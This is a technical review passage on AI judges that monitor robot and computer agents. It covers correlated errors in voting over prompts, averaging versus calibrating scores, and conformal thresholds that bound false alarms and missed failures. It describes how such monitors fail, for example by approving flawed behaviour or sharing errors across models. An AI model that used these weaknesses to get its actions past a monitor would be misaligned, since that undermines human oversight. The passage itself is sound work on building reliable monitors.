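Voting on repeated answers to one prompt is simpler than writing several prompts, and it works if the model's errors vary randomly between answers. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) separates this random error from systematic error in a study of robot policies given reworded instructions. Pooling K answers to the same prompt divides the random variance by K but does not change the systematic error. Pooling answers to different wordings averages their systematic errors. That improves on the original wording only if the other wordings have errors no larger than the original's, or if the errors cancel out. The errors did not cancel out in the robot tests.

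Rewording can also change the question. One of the researchers checked 240 paraphrases that an LLM had approved and judged that 78 of them, about a third, described a different task. If the same happened with a judge's prompts, the votes could disagree because they were answers to different questions.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) asked VLMs to rate a robot's progress in a video from 1 to 5, rewording only the task instruction for the same video. The scores varied much more between wordings than between repeated calls with the same wording. Repeating the original prompt would therefore leave most of that instability in place.

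The GLM results on desktop agents show more random variation. Two runs with the same strict prompt gave different verdicts on 26 of the 139 successes. Still, when one run raised a false alarm, the other usually did too. The published percentages allow a comparison of three ways to get a second opinion:

| False alarms raised by | Second opinion | Share also flagged by the second opinion | Share expected if errors were independent |
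|---|---|---|---|
| GLM, strict prompt | The same model and prompt again | 63% | 25% |
| GLM, lenient prompt | The same model with the strict prompt | 60% or 70% | 23% |
| GLM, strict prompt | Qwen with the strict prompt | 56% | 31% |

None of the second opinions was close to independent. Changing the model came closest, but that comparison involves few runs. The lenient prompt raised only ten false alarms, and the strict prompt repeated six or seven of them (the published figures don't show which). Switching GLM from the strict prompt to the lenient one reduced its false-alarm rate from 23% to 7%, but it also reduced detection and did not make the remaining false alarms less likely to recur.

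Larger studies of text judges measure how much information shared errors remove. If N judges are each correct with probability p and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of their average correctness is

p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N

*Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) uses this formula to explain why adding voters eventually stops helping. With independent errors the variance would be p(1 − p)/N. The correlated judges are therefore worth only this many independent ones:

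effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

However many judges vote, this number cannot exceed 1/ρ.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made from five small open-weight models with two prompt styles each, on choosing the better of two written responses. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. This is a bad sign for prompt ensembles, although both prompt styles gave the judges the same text, with no added reference material like Sentinel's success video and goal images.

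Newer and more accurate models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so their three votes were equivalent to about 1.4 independent votes. Their majority vote was correct on 93.3% of one set of comparisons, while the individual models averaged 92%. On a second set, about safety, the majority vote was correct on 68% and the individual models averaged 71%.

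Kohli (2026) reached a similar result in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, where nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. On the main dataset, the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The best single model matched the panel there and beat it by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two other datasets. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong. More elaborate methods of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

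These judges read text and never watched an agent, so their correlations may not apply to VLMs that judge video. But different VLM judges do share at least one tendency, to approve flawed behaviour. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 13 families of models as judges of web, desktop and robot agents. It found that some judges detected as few as half of the failures, and that this bias made majority voting less effective. *FailBench*, with 2,197 robot attempts, also found that VLMs lean towards predicting success when the evidence is ambiguous.

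This is the opposite of GPT-4o's behaviour on the blanket task. A judge that errs mainly by approving failures has fewer false alarms for a vote to remove, and if each prompt detects less than half of the failures, voting lowers detection further. Andrade and colleagues had more success by changing how they asked, without adding votes. They had the model describe good behaviour before it saw the full run, and then judge the run against that description. This improved failure detection by up to 25 percentage points and accuracy by up to 14.

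## Is averaging scores over prompts better than calibrating one prompt?

A majority vote across prompts counts a low-confidence "unsafe" the same as a high-confidence one. An operator who can read the model's answer probabilities can average them across prompts instead, which preserves that difference and gives a score with an adjustable threshold. The operator could also use a single prompt and correct its probabilities using labelled cases, which requires only one query per new case.

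*Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) compares averaging scores over prompts with calibrating one prompt, using seven VLMs. The models judged still images, some with a written query attached. None of the tests involved an agent acting, so the results show how VLM scores behave but not how often a judge would stop a robot needlessly.

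### Reading a score from the first token

A VLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary and converts the logits into probabilities. Weng and colleagues told the models to begin every answer with U for unsafe or S for safe. They then took the logits of those two tokens at the first position, ℓ(U) and ℓ(S), and computed

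unsafe score = exp(ℓ(U)) / (exp(ℓ(U)) + exp(ℓ(S)))

If the two logits are equal, the score is 0.5. If the logit for U is higher by 2, the score is 0.88.

The formula ignores every token except U and S. This hardly mattered for the three Qwen models, because U and S together received more than 99% of the probability. For Llama 3.2 on one benchmark, they received only 59% on average, so the score reflected what the model would answer if it followed the format, which it often might not.

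A first-token score also requires the model to answer before it writes any analysis, whereas Sentinel's judge first writes and answers questions about the video. Weng and colleagues limit their conclusions to first-token scores, which can disagree with the answer a model gives when it writes freely.

### Measuring the quality of a probability

Suppose a judge gives ten cases a score of 0.99 each, and eight of them turn out to be unsafe. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how much probability the judge gave to the correct labels:

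NLL = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(probability given to the correct label)

A lower NLL is better. The eight correct cases add almost nothing to the total, but each of the two errors adds −ln(0.01), or 4.6, so the NLL, averaged over the ten cases, is 0.93. A judge that scored all ten cases at 0.80 would have an NLL of 0.50. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.69, which is better than the overconfident judge's NLL, although that judge is right eight times out of ten.

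To compute expected calibration error (ECE), cases are sorted into bins by score. ECE is the average gap between each bin's average score and its share of unsafe cases, with more weight given to bins that hold more cases. In the example, all the cases fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.19 for the judge that answered 0.99 and zero for the judge that answered 0.80.

Neither measure counts false alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, both judges flag all ten cases, including the two safe ones. A judge that gives every case the same score, equal to the share of unsafe cases, has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't distinguish safe cases from unsafe ones.

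### How much the score depends on wording

The seven models are open-weight, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Weng and colleagues tested each model on 2,037 images from UnsafeBench and 4,031 pairs of an image and a text query from HoliSafe-Bench, for a total of 14 model-benchmark combinations. About 40% of the cases in each benchmark are unsafe.

For each case, the researchers worded the question in 15 ways. Five prompts allowed only the label, five allowed a short explanation after it, and five allowed a continuation in a set format. All 15 asked for the same decision, to be given as the first token.

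The scores for a single input varied widely across the 15 prompts, with a standard deviation that averaged between 0.16 and 0.30 depending on the model and benchmark. For comparison, the standard deviation would be 0.25 if half the prompts gave a score of 0.45 and the other half 0.95. Most of the variation came from wording, since differences between the three output formats explained only 13% of the variance.

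The models most often misjudged the inputs whose scores varied most between prompts. With Qwen3-VL-8B on HoliSafe-Bench, 15% of answers were wrong for the tenth of inputs whose scores varied least, and 53% for the tenth whose scores varied most. The same pattern appeared in all 14 pairs, so disagreement between prompts could be a reason to refer a case to a person.

Most of the prompts were badly overconfident too. Weng and colleagues ranked the 15 prompts in each pair by NLL and examined the middle one. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points. Gemma 3 on HoliSafe-Bench had the largest gap, with 98.5% confidence and 64.8% accuracy. In every pair, the middle prompt had a worse NLL than answering 0.5 every time.

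### What averaging repairs

Averaging the 15 scores gave a lower NLL than the best single prompt in 13 of the 14 pairs, even though the researchers picked that prompt using the test labels. It also gave a lower ECE in ten pairs. Across the 14 pairs, NLL averaged 1.54 for the middle prompt and 0.68 for the averaged score.

Part of this improvement is mathematically guaranteed. Suppose two prompts give an unsafe case scores of 0.99 and 0.01. Their log losses are 0.01 and 4.61, which average 2.31, but the average score of 0.5 has a loss of only 0.69. Because the negative logarithm is convex, the loss of the average score can never exceed the average of the prompts' losses. The tests found that the average score also beat the best prompt, which convexity does not guarantee.

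An operator does not need to use all 15 prompts. Weng and colleagues tried every possible set of three and found that the typical set recovered 60% of the improvement. Five prompts recovered 76% and seven recovered 83%. But the better sets of three had an NLL of about 0.66, as good as all 15, while the worse ones had about 1.28.

Each query takes little compute because it needs only a single output token. Running all 15 prompts on HoliSafe-Bench took roughly 60,000 queries per model, which eight data-centre GPUs finished in about half an hour. A judge that processes a video and reasons about it would use much more compute per query, and running several prompts would multiply that amount.

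The researchers also tried 12 other ways of pooling the scores without labels. The plain mean had the lowest NLL in 12 of the 14 pairs, and the median ranked last on average. This suggests that voting is a poor source of probabilities, since comparing the median of 15 scores with 0.5 gives the same verdict as a majority vote. The median is always the score of one prompt, so it keeps much of the overconfidence that averaging removes.

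Averaging did much less to help the models tell safe cases from unsafe ones. The mean score's AUROC was higher than the median AUROC of the 15 individual prompts in only nine of the 14 pairs, and it typically beat eight or nine of the 15 prompts. So averaging mainly made the scores less extreme where the prompts disagreed, which reduces NLL whether or not it reduces false alarms.

Even the averaged probabilities were poor on HoliSafe-Bench. Their NLL there was 0.743 on average, against 0.693 for answering 0.5 every time.

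### Correcting scores with labelled cases

Probability calibration fits a function that converts raw scores into more accurate probabilities. Three common methods differ in how flexible that function is. The first two adjust the log-odds of the score, z = ln(p / (1 − p)), and convert the result back with the logistic function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number T, fitted to labelled cases:

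corrected score = σ(z / T)

In the ten-case example, a T of about 3.3 turns every 0.99 into 0.80. A T above 1 moves scores towards 0.5 but never across it, so verdicts at a threshold of 0.5 stay the same. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) fitted one temperature per model to language models that moderate text. This reduced calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 for six general-purpose models, without changing any label. One of the moderators in that benchmark flagged 85% of harmless content, and no temperature would have lowered that rate.

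Platt scaling fits a slope a and a shift b:

corrected score = σ(az + b)

The shift can move scores across 0.5, which helps if a judge is generally too quick to answer "unsafe". Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher raw score never gets a lower corrected score. It fits a step function to the labelled cases, so all cases on the same step get the same corrected score.

Temperature scaling, and Platt scaling with a positive slope, leave the cases in the same order. If the operator resets the threshold to match, the judge flags exactly the same cases as before. Weng and colleagues confirmed this for their averaged scores, where none of 127,428 decisions changed after Platt scaling. Calibrating a score in this way therefore can't improve its trade-off between false alarms and detection.

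Calibration is still useful when the operator sets the threshold by how bad each kind of error is. If missing a failure is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and p is the probability of failure, stopping the agent is the better choice when 10p > 1 − p, or when p exceeds 1/11 (about 9%). That rule works only if cases with a score of 9% fail about 9% of the time.

Calibration also depends on how often failures occur. Suppose a judge's scores are calibrated on data in which 40% of cases are unsafe, and the judge then monitors an agent that is unsafe only 5% of the time. If safe and unsafe cases otherwise look the same as before, a score of 80% now corresponds to about a 24% chance that the case is unsafe. An operator would need to correct for this difference before applying scores calibrated on a benchmark like UnsafeBench to a competent robot.

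### Comparing the two after calibration

To make the comparison fair to the single prompt, Weng and colleagues tried all 15 prompts with each of the three calibration methods and with no calibration, and kept the combination with the lowest cross-validated NLL on UnsafeBench's 8,109 labelled training images. They calibrated the mean score over the 15 prompts on the same images. They then tested both on new UnsafeBench images and, without refitting, on HoliSafe-Bench.

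The table shows averages over the seven models, and lower values are better. The last row shows the results of giving every case a score of 0.403, the share of training images that were unsafe.

| Score | Queries per case | UnsafeBench NLL | UnsafeBench ECE | HoliSafe-Bench NLL | HoliSafe-Bench ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, not calibrated | 15 | 0.624 | 0.109 | 0.743 | 0.163 |
| One prompt, calibrated | 1 | 0.546 | 0.042 | 0.680 | 0.133 |
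| Mean, calibrated | 15 | 0.566 | 0.049 | 0.651 | 0.097 |
| Same score for every case | 0 | 0.666 | 0.022 | 0.685 | 0.026 |

On new images from the benchmark that supplied the labels, the calibrated prompt had a lower NLL than the calibrated mean for all seven models and needed a fifteenth as many queries. But on HoliSafe-Bench, the mean had the lower NLL for six of the seven.

A likely reason is that a prompt selected on one kind of data may have done better partly because of quirks in that data, while an average depends less on any one wording. The tests don't establish this, because they include only one change of benchmark, which also changed the task from judging an image to judging an image together with a query.

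The reversal is also less certain than the averages suggest. Gemma accounts for about half of the gap on HoliSafe-Bench, and without it the mean's average advantage in NLL would fall from 0.029 to 0.018. The researchers' confidence intervals show a clear advantage for the mean on four models but include zero for the other three.

Neither option did well on the second benchmark. The calibrated prompt's NLL was 0.680, barely better than the 0.685 from giving every case the same score.

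A robot operator would rarely have 8,109 labelled cases. Ajith and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned their robot judges on 52 or 100 labelled episodes. With so few labels, a search over 60 combinations of prompt and calibration method could easily pick one that did well by chance. Averaging scores over a few prompts requires no labels, so it is the safer starting point until the operator has collected some.

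### Does averaging reduce false alarms?

For each score, Weng and colleagues chose the threshold that detected the most unsafe training images while flagging at most 5% of the safe ones. They then applied each threshold unchanged to new UnsafeBench images. They included two uncalibrated single prompts, one with the lowest NLL in training and one with the highest detection rate at the 5% limit.

| Score | False-alarm rate | Detection rate |
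|---|---|---|
| Mean of 15 prompts | 6.0% | 29.7% |
| Prompt with the lowest NLL | 5.4% | 17.2% |
| Prompt chosen for the 5% limit | 5.9% | 30.7% |
| One prompt, calibrated | 5.1% | 28.3% |

Calibrating the mean leaves its row unchanged, because Platt scaling preserved the order of the cases.

The single prompt chosen for the 5% limit detected one percentage point more of the unsafe images than averaging scores over 15 prompts, with about the same false-alarm rate and one query instead of 15. The 95% interval for that difference runs from almost zero to 1.9 points, so it is safest to treat the two methods as equal. On data like the training data, averaging did not reduce false alarms compared with the chosen prompt.

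Choosing the prompt with the lowest NLL made two of the seven models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma, worse than chance at ranking unsafe images above safe ones, with AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.37 on the training images. With that prompt, Qwen misclassified 59% of the training images, compared with 31% for a typical prompt. The prompt still had the lowest NLL because NLL penalizes confident errors heavily, and Qwen gave more than 90% confidence to only 29% of its errors with it, compared with 71% with a typical prompt. These two models account for about two thirds of the detection that the seven models lost when their prompts were chosen by NLL.

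None of these scores would make a good alarm for rare failures. If 2% of cases were unsafe, the averaged score would miss 70% of the unsafe cases, and only about 9% of its alarms would be correct. Fine-tuned judges or larger models may do much better, but the tests included neither.

#### The second benchmark

Thresholds set on UnsafeBench gave false-alarm rates far above 5% on HoliSafe-Bench, and the rates differed between scores. To compare the scores fairly, Weng and colleagues used HoliSafe-Bench's labels to find each score's detection rate at the same false-alarm rate. An operator could not do this in advance, but the comparison shows which score separates the cases better.

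| False-alarm rate on HoliSafe-Bench | Detection: mean of 15 prompts | Detection: prompt with the lowest NLL | Detection: prompt chosen for the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.8% | 4.4% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 21.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 18.3% | 28.1% |

The mean detected a larger share of unsafe cases than the single purpose-chosen prompt at 5% and 10%, and a smaller share at 1%. Its lead at 5% comes from one model, InternVL3.5, with which the mean detected 25.5% of unsafe cases and the single prompt 13.2%. Averaged over the other six models, the single prompt detected half a percentage point more than the mean.

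For InternVL3.5, averaging gave some protection against a prompt that worked well on the first benchmark but poorly on the second, much as voting protected against the worst prompt on the blanket task. An operator who has labelled cases from the agent's work can use them to look for a good prompt directly, while one who doesn't can average over several prompts to reduce the risk of relying on a bad one.

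### Weighting the prompts

A plain average gives a poor prompt as much influence as a good one. In 2024, Tonolini and colleagues proposed Bayesian Prompt Ensembles (BayesPE), which weights prompts by their performance on a small set of labelled text examples. *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, 2025) tests BayesPE on images and develops a version that adapts the weights to each image.

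BayesPE chooses weights w that add up to 1 and maximise

Σ wₐLₐ − Σ wₐ ln wₐ

where Lₐ is the sum, over the labelled cases, of the log of the probability that prompt a gave to the correct label. The first term favours prompts that did well. The second is the entropy of the weights, which is highest when all the prompts count equally. The solution is

wₐ ∝ exp(Lₐ)

The score for a new case is the weighted average of the prompts' scores. All prompts start with equal weight, and each labelled case multiplies a prompt's weight by the probability the prompt gave to the correct label. The weights are then scaled to add up to 1.

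The weights can quickly concentrate on one prompt. Suppose one prompt typically gives the correct label a probability of 0.7 and another gives it 0.6. After ten labelled cases the better prompt has 82% of the weight, and after 50 it has more than 99.9%. With enough labels, BayesPE is therefore almost the same as choosing the prompt with the lowest NLL.

That choice failed for Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma. Weng and colleagues did not test weighted ensembles, but by this formula, BayesPE with all their training labels would have given nearly all the weight to the same hesitant prompt that ranked images worse than chance. An operator who uses such weights should also check how well the pooled score ranks images.

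#### Weights that depend on the image

Slyman and colleagues reasoned that the best prompt may differ between types of image, such as photographs and abstract art. Their method, Multimodal Mixture-of-Bayesian Prompt Ensembles (MMB), groups unlabelled images by visual similarity, then learns a separate set of prompt weights for each group. A new image can belong partly to several groups, and MMB blends their weights accordingly.

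The researchers tested it with GPT-4o as the judge. For each of 14,400 pairs of computer-generated images, the model chose the one it preferred, and they compared its choices with people's. The table shows the results with ten prompts and 20 labelled pairs.

| Method | NLL | ECE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, chosen at random | 1.002 | 0.260 | 66.7% |
| One prompt, most accurate on the labelled pairs | 0.618 | 0.127 | 81.2% |
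| Plain average | 0.473 | 0.142 | 80.4% |
| BayesPE | 0.547 | 0.114 | 81.0% |
| MMB | 0.430 | 0.091 | 82.0% |

BayesPE had a better ECE than the plain average but a worse NLL, perhaps because concentrating the weight on a few prompts keeps more of their confident errors. MMB was best on all three measures, though its accuracy was less than one point above the best single prompt's. The benefit was again much greater for the probabilities than for the choices.

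The images may not be why MMB did better. NLL stayed between 0.430 and 0.432 when the number of groups changed from 4 to 64. The published formula also differs from BayesPE by counting the entropy term once for every labelled case instead of once overall. The resulting weights depend on each prompt's average log-probability instead of its total. In the example with 0.7 and 0.6, the better prompt would then get 54% of the weight however many labelled cases there were.

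More even weights alone might therefore explain much of the improvement. Slyman and colleagues say the weights settle on the best prompt for each group as labels accumulate. That doesn't match the printed formula, so their code may work differently. They also call BayesPE the special case of MMB with one group, but under the printed formula, a one-group version would have more even weights than BayesPE. Testing that version would show how much the grouping contributes, but they report no such test.

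A second test used pairs of images between which the judge should have had no preference, so the ideal confidence was 50%. Average confidence was 84% with a random single prompt, 72% with BayesPE, 71% with MMB and 66% with the plain average. The plain average came closest to the ideal, and it needs no labels.

Slyman and colleagues suggest that weighting prompts differently for each image could reduce false positives in content moderation, for instance by distinguishing cartoon violence from photographs of real violence. A runtime judge might benefit similarly if different prompts suited different camera views or stages of a task. Slyman and colleagues did not test either use, and they report no false-alarm rates for any of the methods.

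## How does conformal calibration turn a score into a bound on false alarms?

An operator with a score still has to choose a threshold. With several thousand safe training images, Weng and colleagues could set thresholds whose false-alarm rates stayed close to 5% on new images from the same benchmark. A robot operator may have only 20 or 50 successful episodes, and a threshold that flags 5% of those can easily flag 10% of the next ones. Conformal calibration accounts for the small sample and bounds the false-alarm rate without assuming anything about how the scores are distributed.

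### Setting the threshold by rank

The operator collects n successful episodes, which form the calibration set, and has the judge score each one, with higher scores for episodes that look more like failures. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below a limit δ, the operator sorts the scores and takes the k-th smallest as the threshold, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. From then on, the judge raises an alarm only when an episode scores above the threshold.

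Suppose 19 successful episodes received these invented scores:

0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11, 0.12, 0.14, 0.15, 0.17, 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28, 0.31, 0.36, 0.44, 0.58, 0.81

For a limit of 10%, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, and the 18th smallest score is 0.58. A new episode that scores 0.60 triggers an alarm, and one that scores 0.55 does not.

If the next episode is also a success and conditions have not changed, its score is equally likely to take any rank, from lowest to highest, among the 20. It causes a false alarm only if it exceeds 0.58, which means at least 18 of the other scores lie below it and it ranks 19th or 20th. The chance of that is 2 in 20, or 10%.

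With n episodes, the same argument gives

false-alarm rate ≤ (n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) ≤ δ

Ties between scores can only lower the rate, because an alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold.

The argument assumes that the n + 1 episodes are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. This is weaker than assuming that the episodes are independent. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, give an example from driving. Moments from one drive depend on each other, but any one of them is exchangeable with a calibration set that contains one moment from each of many other drives. If the robot, task or lighting changes, new successes may tend to score higher than the old ones, and the bound no longer holds.

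The bound holds even if the judge is inaccurate. A score drawn at random would meet the 10% limit on false alarms but detect 10% of the failures.

The operator has to choose the model, the prompts and the scoring rule before looking at the calibration scores. If the operator tries 15 prompts on the same 19 episodes and keeps the one with the lowest threshold, the chosen prompt will suit those episodes, and new successes will tend to rank higher than they should. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning the score from one part of the labelled data and making the final conformal correction with another.

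### How many successful episodes are enough?

The k-th smallest score exists only if k is no larger than n, which requires

n ≥ 1/δ − 1

A 5% limit therefore needs at least 19 successful episodes, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest score among them. With fewer than 19, the threshold is infinite by convention, so the judge never raises an alarm. Marques and colleagues add infinity to the list of scores for this purpose.

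Sentinel's test on a real robot fell short of this minimum. Agia and colleagues applied conformal calibration to STAC, Sentinel's detector for erratic behaviour, and their proof uses the same formula for k. In the experiments, they set thresholds at the 95th percentile of the scores from successful episodes, using 50 episodes for each simulated task but only ten for the real robot pushing a chair. With ten episodes and a 5% limit, the formula gives k = 11, but there is no 11th score. STAC did raise alarms in that test, so its threshold must have been finite, and even a threshold at the highest of the ten scores would guarantee only a bound of 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The 5% bound therefore does not cover the real-robot test. STAC raised one false alarm in ten successful episodes there, but ten episodes are too few to show its true false-alarm rate.

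The "+ 1" in the formula also matters for somewhat larger sets. With 50 episodes and a 5% limit, the formula selects the 49th smallest score, which gives a false-alarm rate of 2/51, or 3.9%. An ordinary 95th percentile would be the 48th smallest, which gives 3/51, or 5.9%. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which detects robot failures from the positions and relations of objects, uses the ordinary percentile and so describes its error level as approximate.

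### The bound is an average over calibration sets

The probability in the proof covers the choice of calibration episodes as well as the new episode. But an operator calibrates once and keeps the threshold for hundreds or thousands of episodes, so the true false-alarm rate depends on which episodes were in the calibration set. Agia and colleagues point out that the bound may fail for a particular calibration set, although it would hold on average over thousands of sets.

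If the episodes are independent and no scores tie, it is possible to calculate how often this happens. The true rate exceeds x when at most n − k of the calibration scores came from the highest-scoring share x of all possible successes. For n = 50 and δ = 5%, k is 49, so this means at most one score:

chance that the true rate exceeds x = (1 − x)⁵⁰ + 50x(1 − x)⁴⁹

The true false-alarm rate averages 3.9% across calibration sets, but 28% of those sets would leave the operator with a rate above the 5% limit, and one in twenty would leave it above about 9.1%.

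The true false-alarm rate varies across calibration sets according to a beta distribution. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) uses the tail of this distribution to measure how often an operator draws a bad calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the distribution's variance as δ(1 − δ)/(n + 2), so halving the spread takes about four times as many episodes. With 500 episodes, one calibration set in twenty would result in a true rate above about 6.7%.

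Even a correctly calibrated threshold can exceed its false-alarm target in many runs. With 50 calibration episodes and a 5% target, the true false-alarm rate stays within the target for only 72% of calibration sets. With larger sets, that share falls towards one half, while the overshoots become smaller. This may explain a result in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, by Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026). They calibrated a failure detector for robots in 14 separate runs and found that one standard conformal method met its false-alarm target in only 57–71% of them, even on familiar tasks. They conclude that such methods can give a false sense of safety. But the method may have worked as the theory predicts, since the theory doesn't guarantee that every run will meet the target.

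#### Requiring confidence in the limit

An operator who wants to be confident about one particular threshold can set it higher, which reduces detection. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes how to use the beta distribution to calculate how many calibration cases are needed. In the simplest case, the threshold is the highest of n scores, and the chance that the true false-alarm rate exceeds δ is (1 − δ)ⁿ. This is the same calculation used earlier for a judge that raised no false alarms on the chair task.

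| False-alarm limit | Fewest successes for a bound on average | Fewest successes for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 2% | 49 | 149 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

With these minimum numbers, the threshold is the highest score among the successes, so a single unusual success can set it. To use the second-highest score instead, the operator would need 93 successes for a 5% limit on false alarms at 95% confidence.

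Luo and colleagues argue that conformal calibration needs far fewer examples than a guarantee with a stated confidence, on the order of 1/δ instead of 1/δ². Their comparison uses a general-purpose inequality that would require about 600 examples for a 5% limit at 95% confidence. The exact calculation requires only 59, so the stronger guarantee needs about three times as many examples as conformal calibration's average guarantee, rather than thirty times as many.

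They also explain who needs only the weaker guarantee. A driver who will face at most one dangerous situation needs only a low chance that the warning fails that time. A company with a large fleet has to consider that many warnings may fail together. The same applies to a company that installs one threshold on a thousand robots, because a bad calibration set would give all of them the same excessive false-alarm rate.

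### Calibrating on successes or on failures

Agia and colleagues note that calibrating on successful episodes gives no bound on missed failures, and that such a bound would require recordings of failures. Even with a low false-alarm rate, most warnings are false if failures are rare enough, so they overstate when they write that a low rate makes any warning a likely failure.

Luo and colleagues calibrate on unsafe cases because they regard a missed danger as much worse than an unnecessary warning. The method is the same with the direction reversed. With m recorded failures and a limit ε on the miss rate, the threshold is the j-th smallest failure score, where j is (m + 1)ε rounded down. The judge raises an alarm when a score is at or above the threshold. A new failure scores below the threshold with probability at most j/(m + 1), which is no more than ε.

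Suppose the judge that scored the 19 successes also gave these invented scores to 19 failures:

0.12, 0.21, 0.27, 0.33, 0.38, 0.42, 0.47, 0.52, 0.55, 0.61, 0.64, 0.68, 0.72, 0.77, 0.80, 0.84, 0.88, 0.92, 0.96

For a 10% limit on misses, the threshold is the second-smallest score, 0.21. The two ways of calibrating give very different alarms on the same 38 episodes:

| Limit | Alarm rule | Successes flagged | Failures flagged |
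|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% false alarms | Above 0.58 | 1 of 19 | 10 of 19 |
| At most 10% misses | 0.21 or above | 8 of 19 | 18 of 19 |

A threshold can meet either limit, but the rate of the other kind of error then depends on how much the two lists overlap. Lowering the false-alarm limit to 5%, for example, would move the threshold to 0.81, and the judge would then flag only four of the 19 failures. More calibration data would place the thresholds more precisely, but only a better score would reduce the overlap.

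With too few recorded failures, the false-alarm rate can be high even if the score is excellent. Luo and colleagues prove that any warning rule that uses only the ranks of the scores and keeps misses below ε must raise false alarms on at least 1 − (m + 1)ε of safe cases, where m is the number of recorded failures. With ten failures and a 5% limit on misses, that is at least 45% of safe cases. They find that about one and a half times the minimum number of failures, or roughly 30 for a 5% limit, is enough to avoid most of this problem.

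Failures are usually harder to collect than successes, and the number available for calibration limits how low a miss rate a method can enforce. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses all 25 of its unsafe trajectories of a simulated quadcopter both to learn what is unsafe and to calibrate, so the lowest miss rate it can enforce is 1/26, or 3.8%. A conventional classifier needs separate cases for calibration. The paper sets aside ten of the 25 for this, which raises the minimum to 1/11, or 9.1%. Its warning system also raised fewer false alarms when it used safe trajectories as well as unsafe ones.

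The operator can calibrate on any group of cases for which an alarm would be a mistake. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy, 2026) does this for a system that helps a robot by rewording its instructions. A model predicts how much the rewording will improve the robot's success rate, and the system intervenes only when the prediction is above a threshold. The paper sets that threshold from past cases in which rewording had made the robot do worse. This bounds how often the system intervenes in cases where intervening would do harm. A runtime judge whose alarms can disrupt a good run could use the same approach, though the operator would have to run comparable episodes with and without the intervention to learn which ones it harms.

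### Separate thresholds for each label

An operator with recordings of both successes and failures can calibrate each label separately, a method called label-conditional conformal prediction, which is a type of Mondrian conformal prediction. Calibrating on all cases together would bound only the overall error rate, which can be low when failures are rare even if the judge misses all of them.

Each new episode then gets the set of labels that its score does not rule out. In the invented example, the set includes "success" if the score is 0.58 or lower and "failure" if the score is 0.21 or higher. A score of 0.10 leaves only "success", and a score of 0.70 leaves only "failure". A score of 0.40 leaves both because it is not unusual for either label. If the score separates the labels very well, the thresholds can cross, and an episode whose score falls between them gets an empty set because that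 score is unusual for both labels.

The handling of ambiguous cases determines whether the operator gets a bound on misses or on false alarms. Marques and colleagues raise an alarm whenever the set includes "unsafe", even if it also includes "safe", which bounds missed dangers but not false alarms. To bound false alarms, the judge should raise an alarm only when "safe" is not in the set. The ambiguous cases could also trigger a milder response, such as slowing down or asking a person. In the invented example, asking a person about every ambiguous case would mean reviewing 15 of the 38 episodes.

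Prediction sets let an operator state both limits even when no single alarm rule can meet them. Podolinsky and colleagues instead use a procedure called Learn then Test to look for one threshold that meets both. It checks candidate thresholds against recorded successes and failures and keeps those for which the data support both limits with 90% confidence. The procedure returned no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs, depending on the target. In those cases, an operator would at least learn before deployment that the detector or the data were not good enough.

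Having both limits also gives a minimum for precision. If the false-alarm rate is at most α, the detection rate is at least β and a share p of episodes fail, then

precision ≥ pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

With α = 5% and β = 80%, at least 61% of alarms are correct if 9% of episodes fail, but the guaranteed share drops to 25% if 2% fail. The operator can't estimate the failure rate p from the calibration data and has to estimate it from how often the robot fails in use.

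Separate calibration can also be useful within one label. A 5% false-alarm rate over all successes could be 1% by day and 9% at night, if the robot succeeds equally often in both. Calibrating day and night separately would bound each rate, but a 5% limit would then need at least 19 successes from each. Marques and colleagues note that finite data cannot provide a separate guarantee for every possible scene without further assumptions. They approximate such guarantees by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the current scene.

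### Why a bare verdict is not enough

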